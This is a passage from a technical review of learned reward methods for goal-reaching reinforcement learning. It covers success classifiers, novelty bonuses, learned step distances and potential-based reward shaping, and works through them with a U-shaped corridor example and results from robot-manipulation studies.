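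One extra example among 2,048 has little effect on a single gradient step, and with batches of 32, only one batch in 64 would contain it. Li and colleagues therefore include the query state in every batch at a reduced weight, which leaves the total loss unchanged but makes the adjustment much steadier. More gradient steps bring the scores closer to the exact ones, though one step was enough for good performance.

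A query now takes about 0.009 seconds, which is 1,600 to 2,300 times faster than refitting but still about 20 times slower than an ordinary classifier. Because the agent also spends time acting and updating its policy, a training round takes only 1.5 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier. The agent performed much worse when Li and colleagues took one gradient step from a network without meta-learning.

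### Novelty bonuses on an ordinary classifier

One can also keep the ordinary classifier and pay the agent separately for visiting unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log p(s) + β · n(s)

where n(s) measures novelty and β sets its weight. A common choice for n comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They fix one network with random weights and train a second to predict its output on the observations the agent collects. The prediction error is the bonus, and it shrinks as the second network trains on similar observations. With it, their agent beat average human performance at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards, without any demonstrations.

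The bonus does not depend on the goal, and its weight is hard to choose. With the corridor's steepest classifier, log p is −6.0 in the dead end and −31.9 one step right of the start. A bonus of at most 1 would hardly affect the agent's choice between these states, while a very large bonus would outweigh the task reward. Li and colleagues tried weights of 1, 5 and 10 in their comparison. CNML needs no weight because it scores an unknown state at 0.5 and a known success near 1 on the same scale.

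Another solution is to give the bonus to a different policy. In R3L, Zhu and colleagues use random network distillation only to train a second policy, which seeks out unfamiliar states and takes over at regular intervals. The bonus therefore never alters the reward for the task. They tested this on a real three-fingered hand with a camera as its only sensor. The hand learned to turn a valve in 17 hours and to slide beads along a rod in 5, and it then succeeded from nearly all starting positions. With VICE alone, it failed from most of them. The gain does not come from exploration alone, because nobody reset the objects between attempts and the second policy also provided the varied starting positions that a person would otherwise have set up.

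### Seven simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested MURAL in simulation with 150 goal examples per task. A learner succeeded if it brought the relevant object, or itself, within a set distance of the goal.

| Task | What the classifier receives | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag maze | position | 0.5 along the maze |
| Spiral maze | position | 0.5 along the maze |
| Arm pushing a puck | gripper and puck positions | 0.05 |
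| Arm lifting a ball | gripper and ball positions, grip | 0.06 |
| Arm opening a door | gripper position, door angle | 0.035 radians (2°) |
| Four-legged "ant" in a maze | body and joint positions | 5 along the maze |
| Robotic hand moving an object | object position | 0.06 |

Li and colleagues compared it with VICE, which uses an ordinary classifier, and with VICE plus a novelty bonus. The bonus was random network distillation for the manipulation tasks and the exact inverse visit count for the mazes. Other agents learned from an estimated number of steps to the goal, the straight-line distance to it, or a sparse reward. Others used exploration methods that ignore the goal. The researchers ran five random seeds per method and tuned the main competitors on each task, for example by trying VICE with and without mixup.

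MURAL learned faster than VICE and the learned step distance, and often reached a higher final success rate than most of the other methods. It generally did as well as or better than the straight-line distance, although a reward designed with more knowledge of each task would probably have been harder to beat. The most informative comparison is with VICE plus exact visit counts in the mazes. That agent did worse than MURAL even though it had both a success classifier and a perfect measure of novelty, which suggests that MURAL benefits from how its score combines the two.

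The agent's movements support this interpretation. By the end of training, MURAL had visited only about 70% of the state space, mostly states that brought it closer to the goal. In the ball task, MURAL's reward rose smoothly as the ball's height approached that in the goal examples, even when the arm had never lifted the ball that high. The ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary with no useful slope.

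Two further experiments separate the effect of counting visits from that of generalisation. In the first, Li and colleagues divided the zigzag maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar descriptions and a classifier could not generalise usefully. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs and VICE did not, as the visit-count theorem would suggest. MURAL did better with the original coordinates, so it also benefits from similarity between states when that similarity is informative. In the second experiment, they trained the CNML classifier only on visited states, which reduces it to a novelty measure, and added its score to the reward from an ordinary classifier. This combination performed poorly.

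Several competing methods seemed to improve during training when progress was measured by distance to the goal, but their success rates and the states they visited showed that they were often stuck in local optima. For example, an arm can bring a ball closer to a raised target by pushing it along the table to the spot beneath, without ever lifting it. A falling average distance is therefore weak evidence that an agent is learning the task. The same caution applies to the original VICE experiments, which compared methods by final distance.

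One test used incomplete goal examples in a two-sided maze. The examples showed only the goals on the left, but the environment also gave a sparse reward at five closer places on the right. MURAL went left at first, but kept exploring both sides and eventually settled on the right, while VICE only went left and got stuck. Continued exploration helped MURAL because it found the sparse reward. Without that reward, exploring further would only have delayed the agent.

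### Images and real robots

MURAL appears to have been tested only in simulation, with a few numbers as the classifier's input. Li and colleagues leave real-world problems to future work. With camera images, the weighting by distance between inputs would have all the faults of pixel distance. Almost every image would be new, so whether the agent has "visited" a state would depend entirely on which images the network treats as similar.

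Later work reused the idea mainly to choose what an agent should practise. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) tests a method called OUTPACE in simulated mazes and manipulation tasks. The agent first practises reaching states that MURAL's type of classifier scores near 0.5, and later states that resemble the goal. The reward comes from a separate estimate of distance in steps. Numerical errors sometimes made the classifier treat areas near the start, or at the boundary of explored territory, as uncertain, so OUTPACE also favours practice goals that are many steps from the start. Inference in OUTPACE was still slow.

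A classifier that needs less computation followed the same year. In *Diversify & Conquer*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) train a network with several outputs, usually two. Training makes both outputs classify goal examples and visited states correctly, but makes them statistically independent on states drawn at random from the whole state space. Where there are no data, one may give 1 and the other 0, and their average of 0.5 becomes the reward, as in MURAL. Computing the reward takes one pass through the network and no gradient step. Replacing it with a sparse reward hurt performance on tasks with complicated movements. The method needs known limits on the state space to draw its random states, and Cho, Lee and Kim say it is hard to extend to images because they add noise to the goals during training.

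Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023) report in *CQM* that classifiers like MURAL's become worse at picking out unexplored areas as the number of dimensions grows. They return to counting, using an autoencoder to assign each image one code from a limited list and tallying recent visits to each code. The agent then practises reaching codes that are rare and far from the start. In one simulated maze, this worked about as well from a first-person camera view as from numerical states. But the method uses the counts only to choose practice goals, and the reward for reaching those goals is sparse.

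Classifier rewards on real robot arms have not so far used such uncertainty estimates. Sharma and colleagues smooth their image classifier with mixup and with spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply a network's output can change. Johannsmeier and Narang use an ordinary classifier with no term for uncertainty.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds an exploration reward without measuring novelty, and uses a large vision-language model as the success classifier. At the start of each episode, a video generator produces a clip of the task being done successfully from the current scene. The agent earns a dense reward for following the clip. If any camera image comes close enough to the clip's final frames, the program shows the closest image to the vision-language model and adds a reward if the model classifies it as a success.

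This selection keeps the model away from images on which it is inaccurate. In a test on closing a tap, it recognised every success when the arm was near its position in the expert frames, but only 20% when the arm was elsewhere. The system learned 12 simulated tasks and 3 tasks on a real arm without any true reward, and outperformed the competing methods on all of them. Its exploration depends on the generated clip showing a route the robot can follow.

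## Rewards that estimate the steps remaining

At the start of the U-shaped corridor, the correct move is to the right. For an agent that has not yet explored, none of the rewards described so far increases with that move. The number of steps remaining does fall, from 17 to 16, but that number is difficult to learn.

### Discounted future success

Suppose an episode may break off at any time, and continues past each step with probability γ. The discounted future success F(s) is the probability that an agent in state s reaches the goal before the episode breaks off. If T is the number of steps the agent takes to get there, then

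F(s) = E[γ^T]

where E is the average over everything that depends on chance, and an attempt that never arrives counts as 0. When nothing depends on chance and the agent takes the shortest route, T is the step distance d, so

F(s) = γ^d and log F(s) = d · log γ

With γ at 0.9, log γ is −0.105, so each step closer to the goal adds 0.105 to log F.

| Cell | Steps to goal | F | log F |
|---|---|---|---|
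| (5,0), start | 17 | 0.167 | −1.79 |
| (4,0), one step left | 18 | 0.150 | −1.90 |
| (6,0), one step right | 16 | 0.185 | −1.69 |
| (0,0), dead end | 22 | 0.098 | −2.32 |
| (10,0), lower corner | 12 | 0.282 | −1.26 |
| (1,2), beside the goal | 1 | 0.900 | −0.11 |
| (0,2), goal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

F and d can each be computed from the other, so a classifier of future success and a distance in steps carry the same information. Both are also forms of a value function, which gives the expected return from each state. If the agent receives 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, its expected discounted return is F, apart from one factor of γ. HIL-SERL's learner built estimates of this kind backwards from its demonstrations. VICE's at-least-once condition also concerns future success, but it has no discount, so a late arrival counts as much as an early one.

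In the corridor, minus the step distance is a faithful reward. After t steps, the agent can be no closer than 17 − t steps to the goal, and the shortest route achieves this minimum at every t. The shortest route therefore has the highest return for any discount or episode length. Over 50 steps, the total reward is −136 for going to the goal and −1,090 for going to the dead end. The dead end is no longer a local optimum, because every step away from it raises the reward.

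The sign of the reward still matters. If the episode ends at the goal, F would reward waiting on (1,2), as other positive rewards do, whereas −d and log F penalize waiting.

### When arrival is uncertain

F and the expected number of steps can rank routes differently when the number of steps is random. In *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021) prove that F is at least γ raised to the expected number of steps, and that the two are equal only if the number of steps never varies. With γ = 0.9, a route that lasts either 2 or 20 steps with equal probability has an F of 0.47, while a route that always lasts 11 steps has an F of 0.31. An agent that maximises F chooses the first route, but one that minimises the expected number of steps has no preference, because both routes average 11 steps.

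The difference is larger when an attempt can fail. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a risky path leads to the goal in two steps with probability p and otherwise ends in a state with no exit, while a safe path always takes three steps. At γ = 0.9, F is 0.81p for the risky path and 0.729 for the safe one, so the risk is worth taking only if p exceeds 0.9. The expected number of steps on the risky path is infinite for any p below 1. But the average over only the attempts that reach the goal is two steps whatever p is, so the risky path looks better even if it nearly always fails.

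### Counting steps within an attempt

Dynamical distance learning, the method of Hartikainen and colleagues, uses that last kind of average. It picks two states from the same attempt, the i-th and a later j-th, and trains a network to predict the gap j − i from the pair. Training needs no reward or goal, but it needs recent attempts, because the number of steps between two states depends on the policy, and data from an older, less skilled policy would overstate the distance. The gaps in the data also can't exceed the length of an episode, which biases the estimates towards zero.

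A policy that always moved to the state with the smallest predicted distance would take the risky path. Hartikainen and colleagues instead use minus the distance as a reward and have a standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the return, so an agent that takes the risk and fails keeps receiving large negative rewards while it is far from the goal. In a simulated valve-turning task, the simpler policy failed even though the task was deterministic, and they do not fully understand why.

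A person looks at the end states of a few recent attempts and chooses the one closest to the desired outcome. That state serves as the goal until the person chooses again. The network therefore only has to estimate distances to states the agent has already reached.

In the main experiment, a real robotic hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. It learned this in eight hours, with a person making ten choices during the first four. It did about as well as with a hand-designed reward that used the true state, or with VICE, a success-classifier method that needed 20 goal images. The advantage over VICE was less human effort, since pressing a button is easier than arranging and photographing a scene. Turning a valve involves no obvious detour, so this experiment provides little evidence about tasks that require one, where a step distance should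 help most.

A world model can supply the fresh attempts this approach needs. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) also uses the negative of a predicted number of steps as the reward, but its training pairs come from attempts the current policy makes inside the world model.

### A potential with a limited slope

Durugkar and colleagues define the time-step metric as the expected number of steps before the current policy first reaches the goal. It is 0 at the goal, and elsewhere it is 1 plus the average distance from the next state. Unlike Hartikainen and colleagues' distance, it accounts for failed attempts. Durugkar and colleagues consider the metric as hard to estimate directly as a value function, so their method, Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation, learns a different function that guides the policy to the same goal.

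That function is a potential f, which assigns a number to each state. Training raises f at the goal, lowers it at the states the agent visits, and penalises any step over which f changes by more than 1. If the data cover the whole corridor, the largest gap this limit allows between the goal and another cell is the number of steps between them. The potential therefore settles at minus the number of steps remaining, plus a constant. The reward is the potential of the state the agent reaches, shifted so that it is never positive.

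The potential can also guide an agent that has not yet found the goal. Training lowers f where the agent spends its time and raises it at the goal, so the agent moves on in the direction where f rises most steeply. Durugkar and colleagues compare this to A*, a route-finding algorithm that starts with an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance and corrects it along the way. Until the agent has been around the corner, the slope of f depends partly on how the network generalises to cells it has no data on.

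They tested this in a grid world much like the corridor, where the goal is inside a room and the agent has to walk around the walls to find the doorway. With the learned reward, the agent could reach the goal after 100 updates. With a reward only at the goal, it still could not after 500. Straight-line distance, a novelty bonus and step counts learned by regression all failed too, even with up to five times as much experience.

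On three of four simulated robot-arm tasks, the learned reward sped up learning nearly as much as a reward based on the true straight-line distance, which is a good measure of the steps remaining in those tasks. In the fourth task, the arm had to strike an object so that it slid to a target. No reward made much difference, perhaps because the outcome depends entirely on the moment of the strike.

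### Classifying the future

A classifier can learn the same quantity from records of what happened later. In Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, the classifier receives a state, an action and a candidate state g, and estimates whether g came later in the same attempt. For a positive example, the program looks a random number of steps ahead, with each further step less likely by a factor of γ. For a negative, it takes a state from a random point in the data. The odds p/(1 − p) of the best possible classifier are

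P₊(g | s, a) / P(g)

where P₊ is the discounted probability of being at g later and P(g) is the share of g among the negatives. Since P(g) is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it when choosing between them. For an agent that takes the shortest route through the corridor and stays at the goal, the logit rises by 0.105 with every step closer, exactly as log F does.

This version again needs attempts by the current policy. A second version avoids that by bootstrapping, which means training an estimate partly on the model's own estimate for the next state. For each recorded step, the classifier trains on three examples:

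- the actual next state, labelled 1, with weight 1 − γ
- a random state g, labelled 0, with weight 1
- the same g, labelled 1, with weight γw, where w is the classifier's current odds of reaching g from the next state

The record now has to supply only one step at a time, so data from any policy will do.

C-learning closely resembles an older technique, Q-learning with relabelled goals, which trains a value function on stored steps after replacing the original goal with another state. The older technique is sensitive to the share of replacement goals drawn at random. Eysenbach and colleagues derived a best share of (1 + γ)/2, and the best value in their experiments was very close to this. They also compared how accurately each method predicted where a policy would go in a small simulated world. C-learning's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's when the data came from a different policy,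 and less than a third of Q-learning's when the data came from the same policy.

C-learning aims at one goal state. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) instead defines the goal by a set of success examples, as an ordinary success classifier does. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier whose odds equal the discounted probability of future success. Success examples get the label 1. For a state the agent has visited, the target odds are γ times the odds at the next state. If the next state's odds are 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the target odds are 0.45, which corresponds to a label of 0.31. When success is certain and lasting, the odds are 1, so the classifier outputs 0.5. At the start of the corridor it would output 0.14.

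The examples do not determine how good each outcome is. Someone who tidies a room may put most things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. RCE then rates the eye-level shelf as the better outcome because it is common among the examples and rare in the robot's data. Success classifiers that draw their negatives from the policy's data share this bias.

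Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. It outperformed every competing method, including VICE, on all seven. It also learned some tasks on which the others made no progress, such as hammering in a nail and moving an object between bins. But the classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, and neither RCE nor the other methods did well on harder tasks that used camera images.

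### Step distance as an inner product

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned the future classifier back into a latent-space measure. One encoder maps the current state and action to a vector, another maps the goal to a vector, and the logit is their inner product. Training uses the same kind of positives and negatives as C-learning, so the optimal inner product is log P₊(g | s, a) − log P(g). The inner product reflects how soon one state follows another, whereas a reconstruction encoder arranges states by appearance. The policy learns to pick the action with the largest inner product, without a separate reward.

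This was the only method in the comparison to solve a simulated task of moving an object from one bin to another when given the numerical state. When given images, it succeeded less than half the time, while the other methods made no progress.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) used networks with up to 1,024 layers, instead of the usual two to five, and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50. More recent work on goal-reaching includes *ChronoSRL* (2026) and *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

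### Measuring the way to an unreached goal

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that estimating the steps remaining is as hard as solving the task. To learn that the start is 17 steps from the goal, an agent needs experience that connects the two, and an agent with that experience has already done the hard part. An agent that has explored only the lower arm has no record of any step into the upper one, so its estimate for the goal depends entirely on how the network generalises. A network that generalises by position will favour the dead end, just as appearance-based distances do.

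The objection is too strong in one respect, because the experience can come from a poor policy. For an agent that moves at random in the corridor, F at γ = 0.9 is 0.00036 at the start, 0.00057 one step right and 0.00023 one step left. These values are hundreds of times too low, but they increase toward the goal, so a policy that follows them will improve. The data must still contain some arrivals, which are rare for a random agent.

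Bootstrapping can learn from data in which no single attempt connects the start to the goal. Suppose one attempt runs from the start to an intermediate state, and another runs from that state to the goal. Regression on step gaps has no example of the whole route, but a bootstrapped estimate passes the goal's score back along the second attempt to the intermediate state, then along the first attempt to the start. Errors spread the same way. When Hartikainen and colleagues replaced their regression with bootstrapping, their method failed at the simulated valve task, both from images and from numerical states. RCE worked much better when its estimates drew on several recorded steps at a time.

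Relabelling, which Davchev and colleagues used to learn from attempts that missed their goal, also helps an agent learn step distances. *ViSA* (2026) describes the visited states in contrastive training as pseudo-goals, and every attempt supplies many of them. Even if it never succeeds, the agent can therefore learn the distances between all the places it has visited, but in principle it learns nothing this way about places it hasn't visited.

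In practice, estimates for a goal the agent has never reached can be quite informative, as Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. They had expected their method to fail because these estimates would be "bogus". They used contrastive training but gave the agent the same difficult goal in every attempt. A random policy never reached the goal in 600,000 episodes on each of the three robot-arm tasks, or in 400,000 episodes in a spiral maze.

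| Task | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Inserting a peg | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |

Long before these successes, the simulated arm had learned to move its gripper, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. The method also outperformed an ordinary learner with a dense reward. In the spiral maze, that reward was the distance to the goal, and the learner rarely reached the goal. The contrastive agent must therefore have done something more useful than move toward states that looked close to the goal.

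Liu and colleagues do not know what caused the exploration. It depended on the inner product, since a single network that took the state, action and goal together explored poorly. When they set an impossible goal in a maze, the agent seemed to head for it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. The estimates for an unreached goal can therefore guide the agent in a useful direction, but they can also mislead it, and nobody can yet predict which tasks they will suit.

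### Step counts from others' successes

The last option is to learn from recordings of someone else reaching the goal. In a recording of a successful attempt, the number of steps left at each moment is the number of frames until the end. *PRTS* (2026) approximates the discounted probability of success at step t of an expert demonstration of length T as γ^(T−t). For a recording of the shortest route through the corridor, this formula would give the start a label of 0.167. Video alone is enough, because counting frames does not require knowing the actions.

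These labels reflect the demonstrator's pace, including pauses and detours. Like XIRL's encoder, they also don't account for the dead end, because no successful video shows it. Examples of it have to come from the agent's own attempts.

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines demonstrations with the agent's own attempts. The agent plans by predicting latent vectors a few steps ahead, and a success classifier classifies each predicted vector as inside or outside the goal region. In long tasks, this classifier doesn't indicate progress unless the plan reaches the goal. At the start of the corridor, for example, every five-step plan would score the same. *LS3* therefore adds a value function, which estimates the return from the plan's last state onwards. A plan that ends at the lower corner, 12 steps from the goal, then scores higher than one that ends in the dead end, 22 steps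 away.

A second classifier estimates whether the agent has previously succeeded from a given state, and the planner accepts only plans that end in states where this is likely. This classifier is also trained recursively, so that states from successful attempts count as safe and other states receive a discounted share of the next state's score. Across all training episodes, the agent succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at a navigation task, 87.0% at moving a jointed arm around an obstacle and 64.8% at pushing three blocks in turn. Without the safety condition, the figures were 81.8%, 73.6% and 36.6%. Both versions used the value function, so the comparison doesn't measure its benefit, and the support for using it comes from the planning argument.

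### Values higher than success

Bootstrapped estimates can also be too high, and a policy that maximises them will find the states where this happens. This is the same problem as classifier exploitation, except that the policy exploits a prediction of future success rather than a classification of the current state. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied it in agents that learn from success examples alone, in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*.

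They started with SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else. They added practice at simple tasks, such as reaching and grasping, each with its own success examples. This greatly improved exploration, but performance on simulated block-handling tasks then deteriorated as training went on. The varied practice had produced many unusual states with inflated values. For example, when the agent grasped two blocks at once or nearly inserted the wrong block, the estimated value was higher than for the success examples.

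Such a value is impossible. If the reward is 1 per step forever after success and γ is 0.9, a success example has a value of 10, and no earlier state can have a higher value. The full method, VPACE, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the amount by which a value exceeds the average for the success examples. The penalty also applies to values below the lowest possible return. With it, the estimates stayed within bounds and the agent learned the block tasks reliably. On simpler tasks, where values had not grown out of control, the penalty made no difference.

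VPACE also worked on a real arm, with 50 success examples per task that took less than a minute to collect. The arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while plain SQIL learned neither.

Adding complete expert demonstrations to the success examples lowered peak performance in simulation. The agent received the same reward for reaching a state halfway through a demonstration as for finishing the task. RCE also failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it complete demonstrations instead of final states. Complete demonstrations help only if the training method accounts for how far each frame is from the end.

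RCE does not need the penalty, because its target for an ordinary state is always below the label of 1 that success examples receive. Yet Ablett and colleagues found that SQIL nearly always beat RCE, even when SQIL was trained without the penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues had earlier found RCE clearly better than SQIL. Ablett and colleagues also ran the original RCE code, and it did no better than their own version. Keeping values within bounds is evidently not enough to make them useful, and which method learns faster seems to depend on implementation details.

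## Combining a distance with a success classifier

A new agent in the U-shaped corridor has no experience of the route, so it cannot yet estimate the steps remaining, but it can use a latent distance and a success classifier from the start. Several recent systems combine the two because the distance gives a dense reward that can mislead the agent, while a classifier with a cut-off gives a more accurate but sparse reward.

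The simplest combination adds a bonus β to the distance reward at every step where the classifier's output reaches a cut-off τ:

r(s) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖ + β · [p(s) ≥ τ]

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

One can also start from a sparse reward for success and add a dense term. In potential-based shaping, that term is the change in a potential Φ, such as minus the latent distance:

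r(s, s′) = [s′ is a success] + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Other systems add a progress term g with a weight λ, and learn g from videos or from the agent's own attempts:

r(s, a) = [s is a success] + λ · g(s, a)

### How large the bonus has to be

In the corridor, an agent that reaches the goal collects β at every remaining step. Going to the goal gives a higher return than going to the dead end only if β times the number of steps spent at the goal exceeds the extra distance penalty of going there.

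| Episode length | Penalty, goal | Penalty, dead end | Steps at the goal | Smallest sufficient β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 steps | 106.3 | 39.1 | 1 | 67.2 |
| 20 steps | 106.3 | 45.1 | 4 | 15.3 |
| 30 steps | 106.3 | 65.1 | 14 | 2.9 |
| 50 steps | 106.3 | 105.1 | 34 | 0.03 |

If the episode ends on arrival, the agent collects the bonus only once, and the thresholds for 20 and 30 steps rise to 61.2 and 41.2. With no step limit, a γ of 0.97 and an agent that stays at the goal, a bonus of 0.85 is enough. A bonus that works in one setting can therefore fail when someone shortens the episodes or ends them at success. The required bonus also depends on the encoder, because doubling every latent vector doubles the distances, so the bonus must double too.

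A very large bonus magnifies the effect of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier also accepts the dead end. The agent can reach the dead end 12 steps sooner than the goal, so it collects the bonus 12 more times there. In a 100-step episode, the goal then gives the higher return only if the bonus β is below 8.2. In a 50-step episode, the goal doesn't give the higher return at any value of β.

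Even a well-chosen bonus does not change the agent's first steps, because the distance still leads it left, away from the bonus. The agent needs some other way to reach its first success. The bonus is more useful where the distance already leads the agent almost all the way. For example, when a plug is just outside its socket, pushing it in may shorten the latent distance by very little, and the bonus adds a large reward for doing so.

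### GORDON and the shoe box

Protopapa and colleagues built GORDON on this formula, with β set to 5. Their encoder learns from demonstration videos both to align the stages of different videos, as XIRL's does, and to reconstruct the class and position of every object. It ignores the robot and gives double weight to objects that have moved, so the distance measures changes to the objects rather than the position of the arm.

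The classifier is a small network that takes the encoder's vector as input. Its positive examples are the last 3% of frames in each demonstration, and its negative examples are all the earlier frames. It never trains on the agent's own failures. It also cannot distinguish between two scenes if the encoder gives them the same vector.

For tasks with several stages, Protopapa and colleagues cut the demonstration videos where the slope of the reward changes sharply, then train a separate reward and policy for each segment. At run time, a motion planner moves the arm to the starting pose of the next stage. Splitting a task shortens it and can also correct a misleading distance. If the first stage of the corridor ended at the link, a step to the right from the start would reduce the distance to the stage's goal from 5.10 to 4.12.

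They tested GORDON on seven simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations for the one two-dimensional task and 25 for each of the six three-dimensional tasks. Each success rate is averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. In one task, packing shoes, the robot must open a box and put two shoes in it, one after the other. On this task, they varied the reward but kept the division into stages. The "true bonus" comes from the simulator's record of success.

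| Reward | Opening the box | First shoe | Second shoe | All stages in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| True bonus only | 98.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance and true bonus | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Distance and learned bonus | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% |

The second shoe task is the best evidence for combining the two signals, because neither worked alone and together they succeeded in most attempts. For the first shoe, the bonus accounted for most of the success. The distance alone was enough only for opening the box.

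The results in the table vary too much between runs to show whether a learned bonus is better than the true one. The entries of 80.0% have a standard deviation of 44.7 points, which with five runs can only come from four runs at 100% and one at 0%. The learned bonus therefore did better by avoiding one failed run in five. It may still have a real advantage, because the last 3% of a video includes frames just before success, which gives the agent a slightly larger target.

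Across the four long tasks, the agent completed an average of 74.4% of attempts with GORDON, 49.0% with a hand-written dense reward similarly divided into stages, and none with a single hand-written reward for the whole task. GORDON's results varied widely between runs on the task of taking shoes out of a box. The success rate there averaged 56.2%, with a standard deviation of 33.1, and in one of the five runs the agent never learned even the first stage.

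XIRL, which applies its encoder to raw images, succeeded in 14.3%, 1.2% and 0% of attempts at the three short tasks and never completed a long one. The encoder does not fully explain these failures, since XIRL also had no bonus and no division into stages. Without the bonus, GORDON placed the first shoe in only 2.5% of attempts, even using its own distance.

To test the encoder separately, Protopapa and colleagues divided the average total penalty of successful shoe-packing attempts by that of failed ones, so a lower ratio means a clearer separation. The ratio was 0.63 for GORDON and 0.90 for XIRL. After they changed the colours of the scene, GORDON's ratio stayed the same, but XIRL's rose to 1.76, so successful attempts were penalised more than failed ones on average.

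GORDON is insensitive to colour partly because the simulator supplied the class and exact bounding box of every object, so the encoder never had to find a shoe in an image. Adding random errors of about 1 cm to the boxes did not worsen the ratio, but a real detector can also miss an object or mistake it for another. All the policies trained and ran in simulation.

### Rewarding changes instead of levels

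With a success bonus, the designer must choose β so that the bonus outweighs the summed distance term. Potential-based shaping removes this problem by making the dense part of the reward add up to the same total for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

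[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

Every potential except the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential at the end of the episode is 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The sum is the same for every path from s₀, so this is also true on average when the results of actions are random. In a task that never ends, γ^N shrinks to 0, so the final potential term also goes to 0 as long as the potential is bounded.

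Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, an added reward for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal if it does not have this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen's lecture slides, 2016) gives the well-known example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It earned a reward for moving toward its goal and had no penalty for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap. With a potential, moving back away from the goal would subtract exactly the reward earned by moving toward it.

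*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot locomotion, contrasts potential-based rewards with the usual method, which gives the agent the current value of a measure such as distance as a reward at every step. The latent-distance reward uses the usual method.

With Φ = −d and γ = 1, the shaping reward for a step is the reduction in straight-line distance.

| Part of the episode | Route to the goal | Route to the dead end |
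|---|---|---|
| First step | −0.94 | +0.91 |
| Rest of the walk | +6.32 | +2.47 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Setting the final potential to 0 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Total | 5.39 | 5.39 |

Both routes earn 5.39, the distance from the start to the goal. A success reward of any size now makes the goal the best choice in every episode of at least 17 steps, whereas the plain distance reward favoured the dead end in episodes of up to 50 steps. But the first step left still earns 0.91 and the first step right still loses 0.94, so the combined reward is no better at guiding the agent towards the goal.

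### The potential at the end of an episode

The last row of that table is easy to leave out of a program. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which leaving it out changes the best policy. An agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without that row, entering the first earns 1000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the best policy is to enter the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

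The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out, which in a robot experiment can happen in almost any state. Grześ points out that leaving out the shaping reward on the final step only moves the problem back by one step, because the states just before the end can differ in potential in the same way.

In the corridor, this rule gives an agent that runs out of time at the lower corner a reward of 10.2 on its last step, and an agent in the dead end only 2. This reward exactly offsets what the agent lost by moving away from the goal and keeps the totals equal, though it can look perverse on its own. A learner that isn't given the remaining time can't predict when the reward will come, which may make its value estimates noisier.

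### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that giving a learner shaping rewards based on a potential is equivalent to adding each state's potential to its initial value estimates. Given the same experience, a learner with the shaping rewards and one with only the adjusted initial estimates make the same updates throughout training. They also behave identically under most common methods of choosing actions.

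An ideal shaping potential equals the best achievable return from each state, so the agent has almost nothing left to learn. A potential based on straight-line distance gives the corridor agent a wrong first guess, which it can correct only through experience. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. Keeping the same optimal policy helps little in a task where the agent would need weeks to correct its first guess.

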